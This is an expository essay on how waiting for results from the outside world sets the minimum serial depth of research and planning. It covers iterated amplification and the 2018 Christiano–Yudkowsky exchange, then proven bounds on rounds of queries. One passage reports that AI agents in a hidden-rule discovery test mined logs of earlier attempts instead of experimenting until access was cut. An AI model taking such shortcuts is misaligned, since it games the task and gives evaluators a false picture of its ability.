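# Feedback from the external world as unavoidable serial depth in research and planning

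## Amplified systems, distilled models and feedback from the world

External feedback is information that a person or machine can get only from something outside it. Examples include the yield a chemist measures after running a reaction, the load at which an engineer's test beam cracks, and a chess opponent's next move. Much of research and planning depends on such feedback. If the chemist's choice of a second reaction depends on the yield of the first, the two reactions have to happen one after the other, however skilled the chemist is. Computer scientists call such work serial, as opposed to parallel work, whose steps can happen at the same time. They call the length of the longest unavoidable chain of steps its depth.

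Thinking also has steps that must happen in sequence, but they are much easier to rearrange or shorten. People can do the thinking in advance, divide it among colleagues, or practise until they see at a glance an answer that once took an afternoon. None of this gives them the measured yield of a chemical reaction that nobody has run. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because some training methods aim to turn slow thinking into fast thinking, and they may not help at all when the slow part is waiting for a result from the outside world. Iterated amplification, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, raises this issue most sharply.

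### Iterated amplification

Training a machine-learning system requires a way to tell good performance from bad. A program can do this for a game of Go, and a person can do it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that neither can judge, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. The paper notes that one could try a policy and look at economic growth some years later, but that such slow feedback is very hard to learn from. Its method builds the training signal from thinking rather than from observed outcomes.

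Each cycle starts with a person, H, and a model, X. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes a sub-question that would help. The model answers it. The person reads the answer, writes another sub-question, and after a fixed number of these puts together a final answer. The person and model together form an *amplified system*, which is more capable than either alone but slow and expensive to run. In the second half of the cycle, *distillation*, the developers train the model to predict the amplified system's answer from the original question alone. The resulting *distilled model* answers fast and replaces X in the next cycle. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a post critical of the scheme, writes this as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the model after n cycles.

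In a 2016 example from Christiano, a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, which the model cannot answer on its own. The person instead asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The amplified system answers the question, but it relies on two figures that someone once measured in a laboratory. If the question had been about a compound synthesised last week, the person could have called the model a million times without getting the number, unless there was a theory good enough to compute it.

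At the start of training the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only what the person can answer unaided. The person can then use the model's simple answers to work out slightly harder ones. The model learns these too, and the answers it is trained on keep improving as it does. To reduce the person's workload, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions. They wrote that, if all goes well, the final product approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the person.

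HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealisation of that team. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with such a machine. The person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies, forming a tree.

The 2018 experiments were small. They used five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, and a hand-written program took the place of the human expert. The models learned all five almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed only tens of thousands of examples from the expert of how to split a question, whereas direct training used tens of millions of solved questions. The paper acknowledges that these results don't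 show whether people can split up real problems. They show even less about external feedback, because each puzzle provided all the necessary information at the start and answering it took only computation.

Published training recipes in 2026 show little sign of the full scheme, in which a person's way of splitting questions is the only standard of success. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a model earns credit when an automatic check accepts its answer, is much more prominent. It is the last stage of both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two recipes in RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Distillation on its own is common, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later training of the year's frontier models. The word "amplification" is now used more loosely, and *SAGE-32B* (2026) applies it to a pipeline whose teacher is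 another, larger model. Other work is closer to the original scheme. *D-CORE* (2026) trains a model on its own ways of splitting a task, though with reference solutions to guide them, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) retrains each generation of a model on the previous generation's plans that pass a validity check. In *RISE* the teacher improves along with the student at every iteration, and the combination beats training on checkable rewards alone in mathematics, coding and multi-step agent tasks. The cycle is therefore still in use, mostly with an automatic checker in place of the human judgement in Christiano's scheme.

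### Observations come from outside

The role of the world is hard to see in question-answering, because a question arrives once and the answer ends the exchange. It is clearer in Christiano's more general definition, also from 2016, which covers amplified *policies*. A policy here is a rule that gives the next action for every history of observations so far. Christiano defined implementing an amplified policy as having a process that takes in an observation o[1] and returns an action a[1], then takes in the next observation o[2] and returns a[2], and so on. The process can be arbitrarily large, and can create any number of copies of a weaker model that talk to each other, share a memory and run programs.

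All of that machinery operates between an observation and the action that follows it. The observation o[2] comes from the outside world after a[1], and often because of it, as when a chemist sees the yield of a reaction they chose to run. A larger process may choose a better a[1] and predict o[2] more accurately, but it still has to receive o[2] from the world.

Christiano's set-up simplifies by assuming that feedback from the world is immediate. The process has a time limit, one day in his example, and sees the next observation as soon as it submits an action. This assumption is sensible for Christiano's question, which was what a policy could do, but it leaves out the delay between action and observation, which matters most for how long the work takes.

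### The exchange of 2018

The status of empirical knowledge came up again in the discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published on its blog on 19 May 2018 (MIRI 2018). Yudkowsky's own objection was mostly about thinking. He asked how a crowd of agents who know only arithmetic, and who each work for a short time, could invent an advanced technique such as Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that draws on calculus. No single agent has time to understand the technique, and if the agents instead carry out steps of a calculation that none of them understands, their good intentions cannot control the outcome.

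In the comments, a reader applied the objection to science. The reader was willing to believe that a long line of scientists, each working for a week, could match the progress of one scientist working for a year. But the reader thought it looked hopeless with ten minutes each, even for ten million scientists, unless they turned into "human transistors". The reader compared them to the alchemists, who passed their insights down through generations but could still think only thoughts that fit into a lifetime.

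The relevant reply is Christiano's, since its writer cites as his own an earlier discussion headed "An Example Obstruction", which appears in Christiano's text of October 2016. That discussion describes a random function encoded in one person's brain, which nobody else can evaluate without asking that person. In the reply, he considers a scientist who has learned to do a task but whose skill cannot be extracted through short messages. He argues that an amplified system would have to rebuild the skill from scratch, and that if the skill rests on facts about the external world, the system could rebuild it only by interacting with that world.

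Christiano did not count this as a defeat. He wrote that nobody had expected amplification to supply empirical knowledge without contact with the world, and that he wanted it to provide "a good policy for handling empirical data" whenever such data arrived. He was happy to leave out the facts in the scientist's head, learn a rule that leads from data to behaviour, and then give that rule the data. He still considered it an open question whether enough copies of a person who had never trained for the task could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. In 2016 he had argued in much the same way that a system that can interact with a person for only one day may be unable to find out what that person values, but could still behave acceptably in the meantime and use the information once it had it.

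As a defence of amplification this seems sound. It would be odd to fault a method of reasoning for failing to know the boiling point of something nobody has boiled. But the defence concedes a good deal, and it leaves out time. Christiano's policy is to have "access to all the empirical information it needs", and everything turns on when. If the information is in a library, the policy can have it on the first morning. If it is the result of an experiment that the policy itself must choose, the policy gets it only after choosing the experiment and waiting for the result, and where a second experiment depends on the first, it has to wait twice. A perfect rule from data to behaviour does not shorten either wait. (Networks that developers train to choose experiments are rules of exactly this sort, and they too wait for results.)

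### Rounds, depth and latency

Counting the waits requires a few terms. A *query* is one experiment, observation or test of the outside world. A *round* is a batch of queries chosen before any of their results are known. Fifty samples that go into the oven together make up one round, but if they go in one by one, each with a recipe based on the previous result, they make up fifty rounds. The *latency* is the time between making a query and receiving its result.

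The *external depth* of a task is the smallest number of rounds in which it can be done with a feasible number of queries per round. The definition needs this limit because a laboratory that could run every conceivable test at once would often need only one round. Laboratories can't do this, so they look at some results before they order more tests. A task whose materials are all available from the start, like the 2018 puzzles, has an external depth of zero.

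*Internal depth* is the corresponding measure for thought: the longest chain of computing steps inside the system in which each step needs the one before. It depends heavily on how one arranges the work. Take a tree in the style of HCH where everyone asks five sub-questions and the tree goes four levels down, so that 625 people at the bottom answer unaided. If everyone sends out all five questions together, the longest chain has nine steps, four of splitting questions, one of answering and four of combining the answers. If everyone waits for each answer before writing the next question, all the steps in the tree fall into a single line:

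156 × 6 + 625 = 1,561

Here 156 is the number of people who ask questions, and each takes six steps, five to write the questions and one to answer. Distillation can change the figure again, because the distilled model does not have to follow the tree. Christiano and colleagues expected that it might learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole.

The internal depth of the same task can be nine steps, 1,561 steps or one quick pass through a network, at least where the questions allow it. But if one of the 625 questions needs a measurement that nobody has taken and that cannot be worked out from what is already known, the answer has to wait until someone takes that measurement, whichever of the three arrangements is used.

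In an invented example, a team wants a coating that will keep steel from rusting in sea water. The team is an amplified system, consisting of one chemist who can call a model as many times as they like. It runs six rounds of laboratory tests. In each round, the team spends three days deciding which samples to make, then leaves them in a salt bath for four days. The team can distinguish ten possible outcomes for each batch, and its choice of the next batch depends on the outcome. We also assume that no plan could succeed in fewer rounds, given the team's initial knowledge and budget. The external depth is then six and the latency is four days. The project takes 6 × (3 + 4) = 42 days, of which the team spends 18 thinking and 24 waiting for the bath.

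## How to tell whether a step must wait for the world

The coating example simply assumed that the work takes six rounds. In a real project someone has to work out which steps need to wait for a result, and three questions, asked in order, usually settle it:

1. Does the information that the system already holds determine the answer, given enough computation? If so, the step is thinking, however long the thinking takes.
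2. If not, would any possible result change what the system does next? If no result would, the system can carry on without one.
3. If some result would, can the system make the query now, or does the query depend on something that has not finished? A query that can start now costs one wait. A query that depends on an earlier one costs a second wait on top.

### What thinking can settle

Here, information determines an answer if the answer is the same in every world that fits the information. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine the millionth digit of pi, whether or not anyone has computed it.

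Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, replied that a few frames would be consistent with far too many possible worlds. The apple might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. Henry Cavendish needed specially built equipment to measure such an attraction, including a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal's own sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

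Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than titotal takes it to be, because considering a hypothesis is not the same as concluding that it is true. Thinking can produce a list of candidate theories, but choosing between them requires an observation about which they make different predictions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and that more intelligence might not help much except in building a bigger accelerator sooner.

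Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is a source in the world, X is the data people have collected from it, and Y is anything a computer produces from X. The quantity I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Processing X can lose some of those bits but cannot add any. Suppose the coating team's records leave all ten outcomes of the next batch equally likely. The outcome then carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, and the team will get all of them from four days in the salt bath but none from analyzing the records.

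But "enough computation" can be an enormous amount. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret seed into a long string that no feasible program can tell from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and someone has seen the first 1,000 bits of the output. Almost certainly only one seed fits, so those 1,000 bits determine all the rest. But finding the seed could mean trying 2²⁵⁶ candidates, and anyone who needs the next bit would do better to wait for it. This is why Finzi and colleagues measure information relative to an observer with limited computation, and by their measure computing can create information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computation makes more of the available information usable, up to a limit set by the information itself.

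### Results that would change nothing

Many unknown facts are not worth waiting for. If the coating team will make the same fourth batch whatever the third one shows, it can start the fourth batch at once. Decision theorists call the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result, instead of before, its value of information. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that each bit a controller gathers lets it reduce uncertainty about the system by at most one bit more than it could by acting without looking. The gain can be much smaller, and it is zero if the controller would have done the same thing anyway.

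Asking whether a single result would change the next step can miss cases where several results together would. A firm's favourite compound may be so far ahead that one bad assay would not dislodge it, though three would. If the firm judged each assay separately, it would wrongly skip all three. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studied this mistake in a setting where a decision-maker uses resources to gather evidence before choosing. A short-sighted rule, which assumes that at most one more piece of evidence will arrive, tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes several pieces. But whenever this rule finds evidence worth gathering, the best possible rule keeps gathering too. So only a "no" for a single query needs to be rechecked by considering combinations of results.

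### Information, objects and time

The word "depends" covers three reasons for waiting. The next step may need *information* from the last one, as when the coating team examines the rust before mixing the next recipe. It may need an *object* that the last step made, such as a cell line or a trained model. Or the *process* itself may take time, like the salt bath. Amodei mentions all three when he notes that experiments often have to come in sequence, "each learning from or building on the last", and that cells and animals run at a fixed speed.

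If learning the current step's result on the first day would let the next step begin at once, the next step is waiting only for information. Learning the result early wouldn't be enough for a biologist making a gene-edited cell line, because they may already know every test they want to run but still need the cells. If a colleague supplies the cells too and the test still needs three weeks of growth, the remaining wait is process time.

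The remedies differ too. A good guess can replace missing information, at the risk of being wrong, but it cannot replace missing cells. Buying the cells from a supplier would help, and a faster assay might too. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over longer periods, for example by developing in vitro tests to use instead of tests on live animals.

A count of rounds leaves out the time spent waiting for the objects a step needs. If a biologist decides on the first day, before seeing any results, how to edit cells and how to test them later, the plan has one round, even though the tests cannot start until the edited cells exist. A schedule based on the number of rounds has to add that delay separately.

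### A random function in one person's head

Christiano's example obstruction, which came up in the 2018 exchange, involves a wait that no amount of cleverness can remove. In *Capability amplification* (2019), a repost of the 2016 text, Christiano imagines that his brain encodes a random function f, which takes any string of 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. The only way to evaluate f is to give Christiano the string at one bit per second, after which he replies with the output.

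Suppose the amplification procedure lasts N = 3 seconds. Christiano can receive at most three bits in that time, so he can reveal f only on strings of up to three bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of these, counting the empty string. Assume the weaker model already knows all 15 values. Because f is random, its value on each of the 16 four-bit strings is a coin flip independent of those 15 values, so the amplified system can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

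The general argument first considers the class of policies that someone could carry out with a lookup table for f on strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in this class gives another policy in the class. Amplification has only two sources of information about f, the starting policy and Christiano, who cannot take in more than N bits in the time, and the table can replace both. Second, no policy in the class can evaluate f on even one string of N + 1 bits. Repeating the cycle doesn't help, because each new cycle has to begin the string again from its first bit. A million copies of Christiano, each listening for three seconds, don't help either, because each copy hears only a short string.

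The procedure fails because of process time, not because it needs a long chain of experiments. Evaluating f on one long string takes a single query, and so a single round, but that query lasts at least one second longer than the procedure does. A procedure with one more second could handle strings of N + 1 bits but would fail at N + 2.

For Christiano, whether the obstruction matters depends on what f is about, and in effect on whether any value of f would change what the system does, and how soon. If f's values are just random bits, nobody needs them, because any other random bits would do as well. If they encode what Christiano values, the system can behave acceptably until it learns them, because it can infer without them that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of the machines they build, and keep those machines competitive. The bad case is when f encodes how to act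 effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy that has learned f may then outcompete one that hasn't.

One commenter on the repost was more worried about human values, arguing that a system with a crude idea of what people find terrible could do catastrophic harm because computers think faster than the people formally in control. That seems right for irreversible actions, where the system needs to know what people would find terrible before it acts.

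### Five cases

*A proof with a computer checker.* The axioms and the statement determine whether a proposed proof is valid, and the system can run the checker itself. The search for a proof may be very long, but it doesn't have to wait for the outside world. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and putting it into the proof language Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The credit is in dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI acted on word of his method for a related problem, which OpenAI denies.

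The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They did no experiments, and experiments on real water could not have settled the question, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous and water consists of molecules. The agents still did a good deal of waiting, but only for things that computers produced. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later it pooled the most useful insights from different groups, and when further training produced a better version of the model, it switched the agents to that. The solution and the insights were information, while the new model was an object. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, humans must still take the small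 step of confirming that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant.

The rules of chess determine the best result either side can force from any position. AlphaZero, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and games it played against itself, without learning from human games. This practice took thousands of hours on specialised chips, but AlphaZero never had to find out anything about the world.

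Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists conditions under which a program can work out a whole plan before it acts: there is only one agent, its actions have predictable effects, nothing else changes the environment, and the agent can see the current state. A sliding-tile puzzle meets them all. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) notes that when a system evolves deterministically, the sequence of actions determines everything that follows, so a sequence chosen in advance is an adequate standard of comparison. Chess has a second agent, so in a particular game a player may have to wait to see the opponent's actual move.

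Running existing code does not require waiting for the world if the system holds the program and its inputs, because these determine the output. Christiano treats running a program as an internal step, and any agent in his most general scheme can do it. But people who build AI agents often describe the same step as contact with the world. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, call it "physical execution" and a severe bottleneck. Their agent predicts which of several programs will do better, then verifies the choice by running code, and it converges six times as fast as agents that rely on execution. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a small model that reads a machine-learning program and a description of its data and predicts the terminal output, including crashes and validation scores. A faster processor can shorten an hour spent running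 a program, but not an hour spent waiting for a reaction in a test tube. Code that fetches today's share prices does depend on the world, whatever machine it runs on.

Computation can't yet replace a drug assay that tests whether a compound kills tumour cells. Even if the laws of physics determine the result, nobody holds the full state of the cell, and the calculation would be too large to run if they did. Amodei, who used to work on measuring proteins, notes that even very large protein datasets omit the type of cell each protein came from and the stage of that cell's cycle. The team therefore has to run the assay, provided that a bad result would make it drop the compound. If the compound is on the shelf, the assay can start today. The animal study that follows may have to wait for all three reasons at once: the team needs the assay result to pick a compound, it needs enough of that compound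 to dose the animals, and the study itself can take months.

*Asking what a person wants.* A person's past choices sometimes determine the answer. For example, nobody has to ask whether a patient wants to avoid needless pain. If those choices fit several answers that would lead to different next actions, someone has to ask. They can ask immediately, but a good answer may take time. Christiano doubts that a day is enough, partly because the person may need a long time to reflect. In that case, the person has no settled answer at the start and needs the time to work it out.

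### Training runs and hidden programs

Training a model is computation, yet researchers plan training runs, wait for them and learn from them as chemists do with reactions. If the hardware behaves predictably, the code, data and random seed determine the result, but usually the only sure way to find out the result is to do the run.

Hay and colleagues give a theoretical reason for treating computations and real-world tests alike. In their model, a computation is a random variable whose value the decision-maker learns by using resources to run it, just as a factory learns about a batch by using resources to test a sample. A decision-maker who cannot foresee the output is equally ignorant in both cases. Hay and colleagues also note that trying a terrible action in a simulation usually takes no more resources than trying a good one, whereas a trial in the real world has real consequences.

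*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can forecast training runs, using 682 real runs. The models saw the first fifth of each run, along with its settings and code, and predicted the rest of the curve. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last value seen, and 1 meant it was perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 of the best curve-fitting method. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance. Letting the models work as agents that could run code and search the literature cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed the score by at most 0.11. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves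 by 39%. In practice, then, a training run is much like an experiment, because more thinking about the same evidence improves the forecast only up to a limit, and results from other runs raise that limit.

Some questions about a training run can be answered by reasoning, without waiting for it to finish. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed fifth of training. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in it. A researcher who only wanted to know which version to prefer could have skipped the wait, but one who wanted to fine-tune the finished model could not, because even a perfect forecast of the loss does not supply the trained weights.

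It therefore makes sense to count training runs as computation when asking what could speed them up, and as queries when drawing up a schedule. The classification changes if the run includes input from the external world, such as ratings that people have not yet given.

A program can also be part of the outside world. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five virtual worlds with invented laws of chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules. An AI system called Albert had up to 24 hours to find the rules using simulated instruments. Running on GPT-5.5, it found all five chemistry rules, but neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. The worlds were entirely computed, but Albert did not have their code, so it had to experiment. In early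 trials, some agents looked for the rules in logs from previous attempts instead of running experiments, until Rowstron and Chadha closed off access to the logs.

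## How many rounds of experiments a problem needs

Computer scientists can prove the minimum number of rounds for some kinds of problem, and this minimum can differ greatly between problems that look alike. For example, two searches might each cover a million possibilities. A team can finish the first in 20 rounds of one test each or in two rounds of 999 tests each. The second takes ten rounds of one test each, and finishing it in nine rounds requires about a million extra tests.

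### Rounds and queries

Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), call an algorithm *r-adaptive* if it makes its queries in r rounds and no query depends on the answer to another query in the same round. Each round may contain polynomially many queries, meaning at most some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. If n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The *adaptive complexity* of a problem is the smallest r for which an r-adaptive algorithm reaches a good enough answer. It is a form of external depth that treats a polynomial number of queries as feasible.

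The definition counts queries, not computation, so a proof that a problem needs at least a certain number of rounds usually holds no matter how much the algorithm computes between rounds. The proof applies both to an amplified system with a billion copies of its model and to one chemist with a notebook.

### A threshold and a chain

Suppose an engineer wants to know the lowest of 1,000,000 power settings at which a component fails. The component fails at the highest setting, and if it fails at one setting it fails at all higher ones. Each test uses a fresh component and shows whether it survives one setting. Running one test at a time, the engineer tries the middle setting, discards half the range and repeats. Twenty rounds are enough, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

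With nine tests at a time, the engineer spaces them evenly and so divides the range into ten segments. The results switch from survival to failure at one point, which leaves a single segment for the next round. Six rounds are enough, because 10⁶ is a million. In general, p tests per round take

rounds = log 1,000,000 / log (p + 1), rounded up

No plan can beat this. The p tests in a round can come out in only p + 1 ways, because every setting above a failure also fails. So r rounds can produce at most (p + 1)^r different sequences of results, and the engineer needs at least a million to tell a million thresholds apart. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, credits the exact formula to a 1985 paper by Snir.

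| Tests per round | Rounds | Tests in total, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

The second search is *pointer chasing*, the subject of Huseynzade's paper. It uses ten tables, each with 1,000,000 numbered places, and every place contains the number of a place. A reader starts at a fixed place in the first table, finds a number there, goes to the place with that number in the second table, and so on to the tenth. Reading one place per round takes ten rounds and ten reads.

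To do it in nine rounds, the reader can follow the chain for eight rounds. In the ninth round the reader looks up the next place in the ninth table and, at the same time, reads the whole of the tenth table. That makes 8 + 1 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,009 reads. Huseynzade proves that nothing cheaper works in the worst case, even if the reader only wants to know whether the last number is zero. With k tables of m places and d rounds, where d is between 1 and k, the smallest number of reads that always suffices is exactly

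(k − d) × m + d

Every round saved thus costs m − 1 extra reads, here 999,999. Doing everything in one round takes 9,000,001.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who makes up the tables as the reader reads them and only has to stay consistent. Huseynzade's opponent fills each place with that place's own number, so reading a whole table reveals nothing about the chain. Putting zeros everywhere off the chain would be too weak, because a reader who saw a last table full of zeros would know the answer without knowing where the chain enters it. The opponent departs from this rule only at the first unread place on the chain. When the reader looks there, the opponent sends the chain to an unread place in the next table that still has one. The reader can therefore get past a table only by using a round on it or by reading all of it. With d rounds, the reader must read at least k − d tables in full,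 at m reads each. Huseynzade found the proof with the help of the AI model Claude and checked the formula in Lean.

The difference between the two searches lies in how many directions one result can point. To merge two rounds into one, the team has to ask at once everything that the second round might have asked. After a single pass-or-fail test there are only two possible next tests, so merging the two rounds takes three tests instead of two. A read in the chain has a million possible results, each pointing to a different place. Huseynzade gives a general ceiling on the price. If the first round makes q queries with V possible answers each, and the follow-up makes q′ queries, merging them costs at most

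(V^q − 1) × q′

extra queries. This is 1 for the halving search and 999,999 for the chain.

The first search does need more tests as the engineer merges more rounds. Merging ten halving rounds into one takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, which is still manageable. Going from two rounds to one takes another 998,001 tests, about as many as the reads needed to save a round in the chain. Each round saved in the chain takes about a million reads because every possible path runs through the same ten tables. If each place led to a table of its own, the number of reads per round saved would stay that low only down to five rounds, each covering two steps. With four rounds, at least one would have to cover three steps, which takes about a trillion reads.

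In the first search, squaring the number of segments per round, from 10 to 100, halves the number of rounds, from six to three. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions*, find a similar trade-off for text patterns whose matching requires answers from an outside source. With at most B queries per round, the number of rounds is inversely proportional to log(B + 1), until it reaches one. They also construct cases in which adding a second round saves as many queries as adding any number of rounds could.

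The number of rounds also depends on what kind of question a test can answer. If the engineer had an instrument that reported any chosen binary digit of the threshold, 20 tests in a single round would find the threshold. The engineer would know just as little about the threshold at the start, but no test would depend on the result of another.

### Problems that need few rounds

The number of rounds matters in clinical trials because doctors treat patients in groups and cannot wait for each result before treating the next person. Statisticians model this as a *bandit problem* with T patients and K options whose average benefits are unknown. The *regret* is the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the best option. A doctor who saw each result before the next decision could keep the worst-case regret to the order of √(KT).

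Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, work out what happens when the doctor sees results only after each of M batches. Apart from logarithmic factors, the √T becomes

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

For a million patients, this expression is 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and about 1,600 with four. With a million batches of one patient each, it is 1,000. On the order of log log T batches are enough to come close to this limit, and Gao and colleagues prove that a lower order is not enough. For a million patients, log log T is about 4.3 in base 2.

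In every batch but the last, the method tries all remaining treatments equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. Every patient in the last batch gets the treatment that looks best. With three batches and a million patients, the first batch ends after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000. The first is small because bad treatments are still in use, and the second is larger because the remaining treatments are harder to tell apart. Letting the doctor choose the batch sizes as the trial proceeds hardly helps.

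Meeting a stricter standard, low regret when some options are much worse than others, takes on the order of log T batches. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical practice often allows far fewer.

Finding the best options can take even fewer rounds when losses along the way don't matter. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) studies how to find the k coins most likely to land heads among n coins with unknown biases. Doing this with as few tosses as the worst case permits takes on the order of log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. It is four for 65,536, since the steps are 16, 4, 2 and 1, and five for every larger number up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so five rounds are enough for any realistic number of coins. The best earlier method needed about log n rounds even to find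 the single best coin.

In both problems, every option is available on the first day. Results affect how often an option is worth testing, but not whether the team knows how to test it. In the chain, however, the reader cannot locate the second place before reading the first.

Balkanski and Singer found a way to use far fewer rounds on a problem that had looked sequential. The problem is to pick k of n items to maximize their combined value when additional items bring diminishing returns, as with sensors whose areas overlap. (Such value functions are submodular.) In each round, the standard greedy method measures what each remaining item would contribute and adds the best one. It takes k rounds and guarantees about 63% of the best possible value.

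Balkanski and Singer's algorithm measures many random sets in each round. If a typical set is valuable, the algorithm keeps a good one. Otherwise, it discards all items that contribute little, which removes a large share of the candidates at once. The algorithm takes on the order of log n rounds and guarantees nearly a third of the best value. Balkanski and Singer also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1/log n of the best value in fewer than about log n / log log n rounds. In a second paper, *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018), they report that later algorithms reached the best possible guarantee, still in about log n rounds.

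The same trade-off appears in research on causes. Observational data can show which variables are linked without showing which affects which. Intervening on a variable, for example by switching off a gene, reveals the direction of its links. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) begins with n variables in a line, where influence spreads outwards from one unknown source. Intervening on any other variable shows which side of it the source is on, so finding the source is the same problem as the threshold search.

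In one round, the number of interventions is of the order of n. In two rounds it is of the order of √n. With 100 variables, for instance, researchers first intervene on every tenth one, which leaves a segment of at most ten, and then intervene on everything in that segment. With r rounds the total is of the order of

r × n^(1/r)

For a million variables, the total is 2,000 experiments in two rounds, 300 in three and 60 in six. Going beyond about log n rounds, where n is the number of variables, brings no further gain. No plan can do better than this by more than a constant factor, because in the worst case the source is always in the longest stretch of variables that the researchers left alone.

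Choo and Shiragur extend the result to causal graphs of any shape. For these graphs, they multiply r × n^(1/r) by the number of interventions needed to confirm a correct guess of the graph. They assume that no hidden variable affects two of the visible ones and that each intervention yields unlimited data. Their motivating example is an institute where scientists propose batches of experiments to laboratory technicians, and every discussion between the two groups takes time.

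Brânzei and Li (2021), in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*, find steep but diminishing gains in the search for a local minimum, a point on a grid that is no higher than any of its neighbours. On a grid with d dimensions and n points along each side, k rounds take a number of queries of the order of

n^((d^(k+1) − d^k) / (d^k − 1))

For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, ignoring constant factors, this gives 1,000,000 queries in one round, 10,000 in two, 2,700 in three and 1,600 in four, the same numbers as for the million patients. Adding a second round cuts the queries by 99%, and later rounds save much less. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026) studies the same question for networks of any shape.

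### Problems that parallel queries do not shorten

A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill never leads to a dip that isn't the lowest point. A non-smooth one may also have creases. Standard methods for finding the lowest point query the function near the current position, take a step and repeat. After r steps the error is on the order of 1/√r, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

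In their second paper, Balkanski and Singer prove that making a million queries in each round would not, in general, speed this up. For functions of n variables, and for up to about n^(1/3) rounds, no algorithm with polynomially many queries per round has a better rate than one with a single query per round. They acknowledge that Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994 for a different measure of distance.

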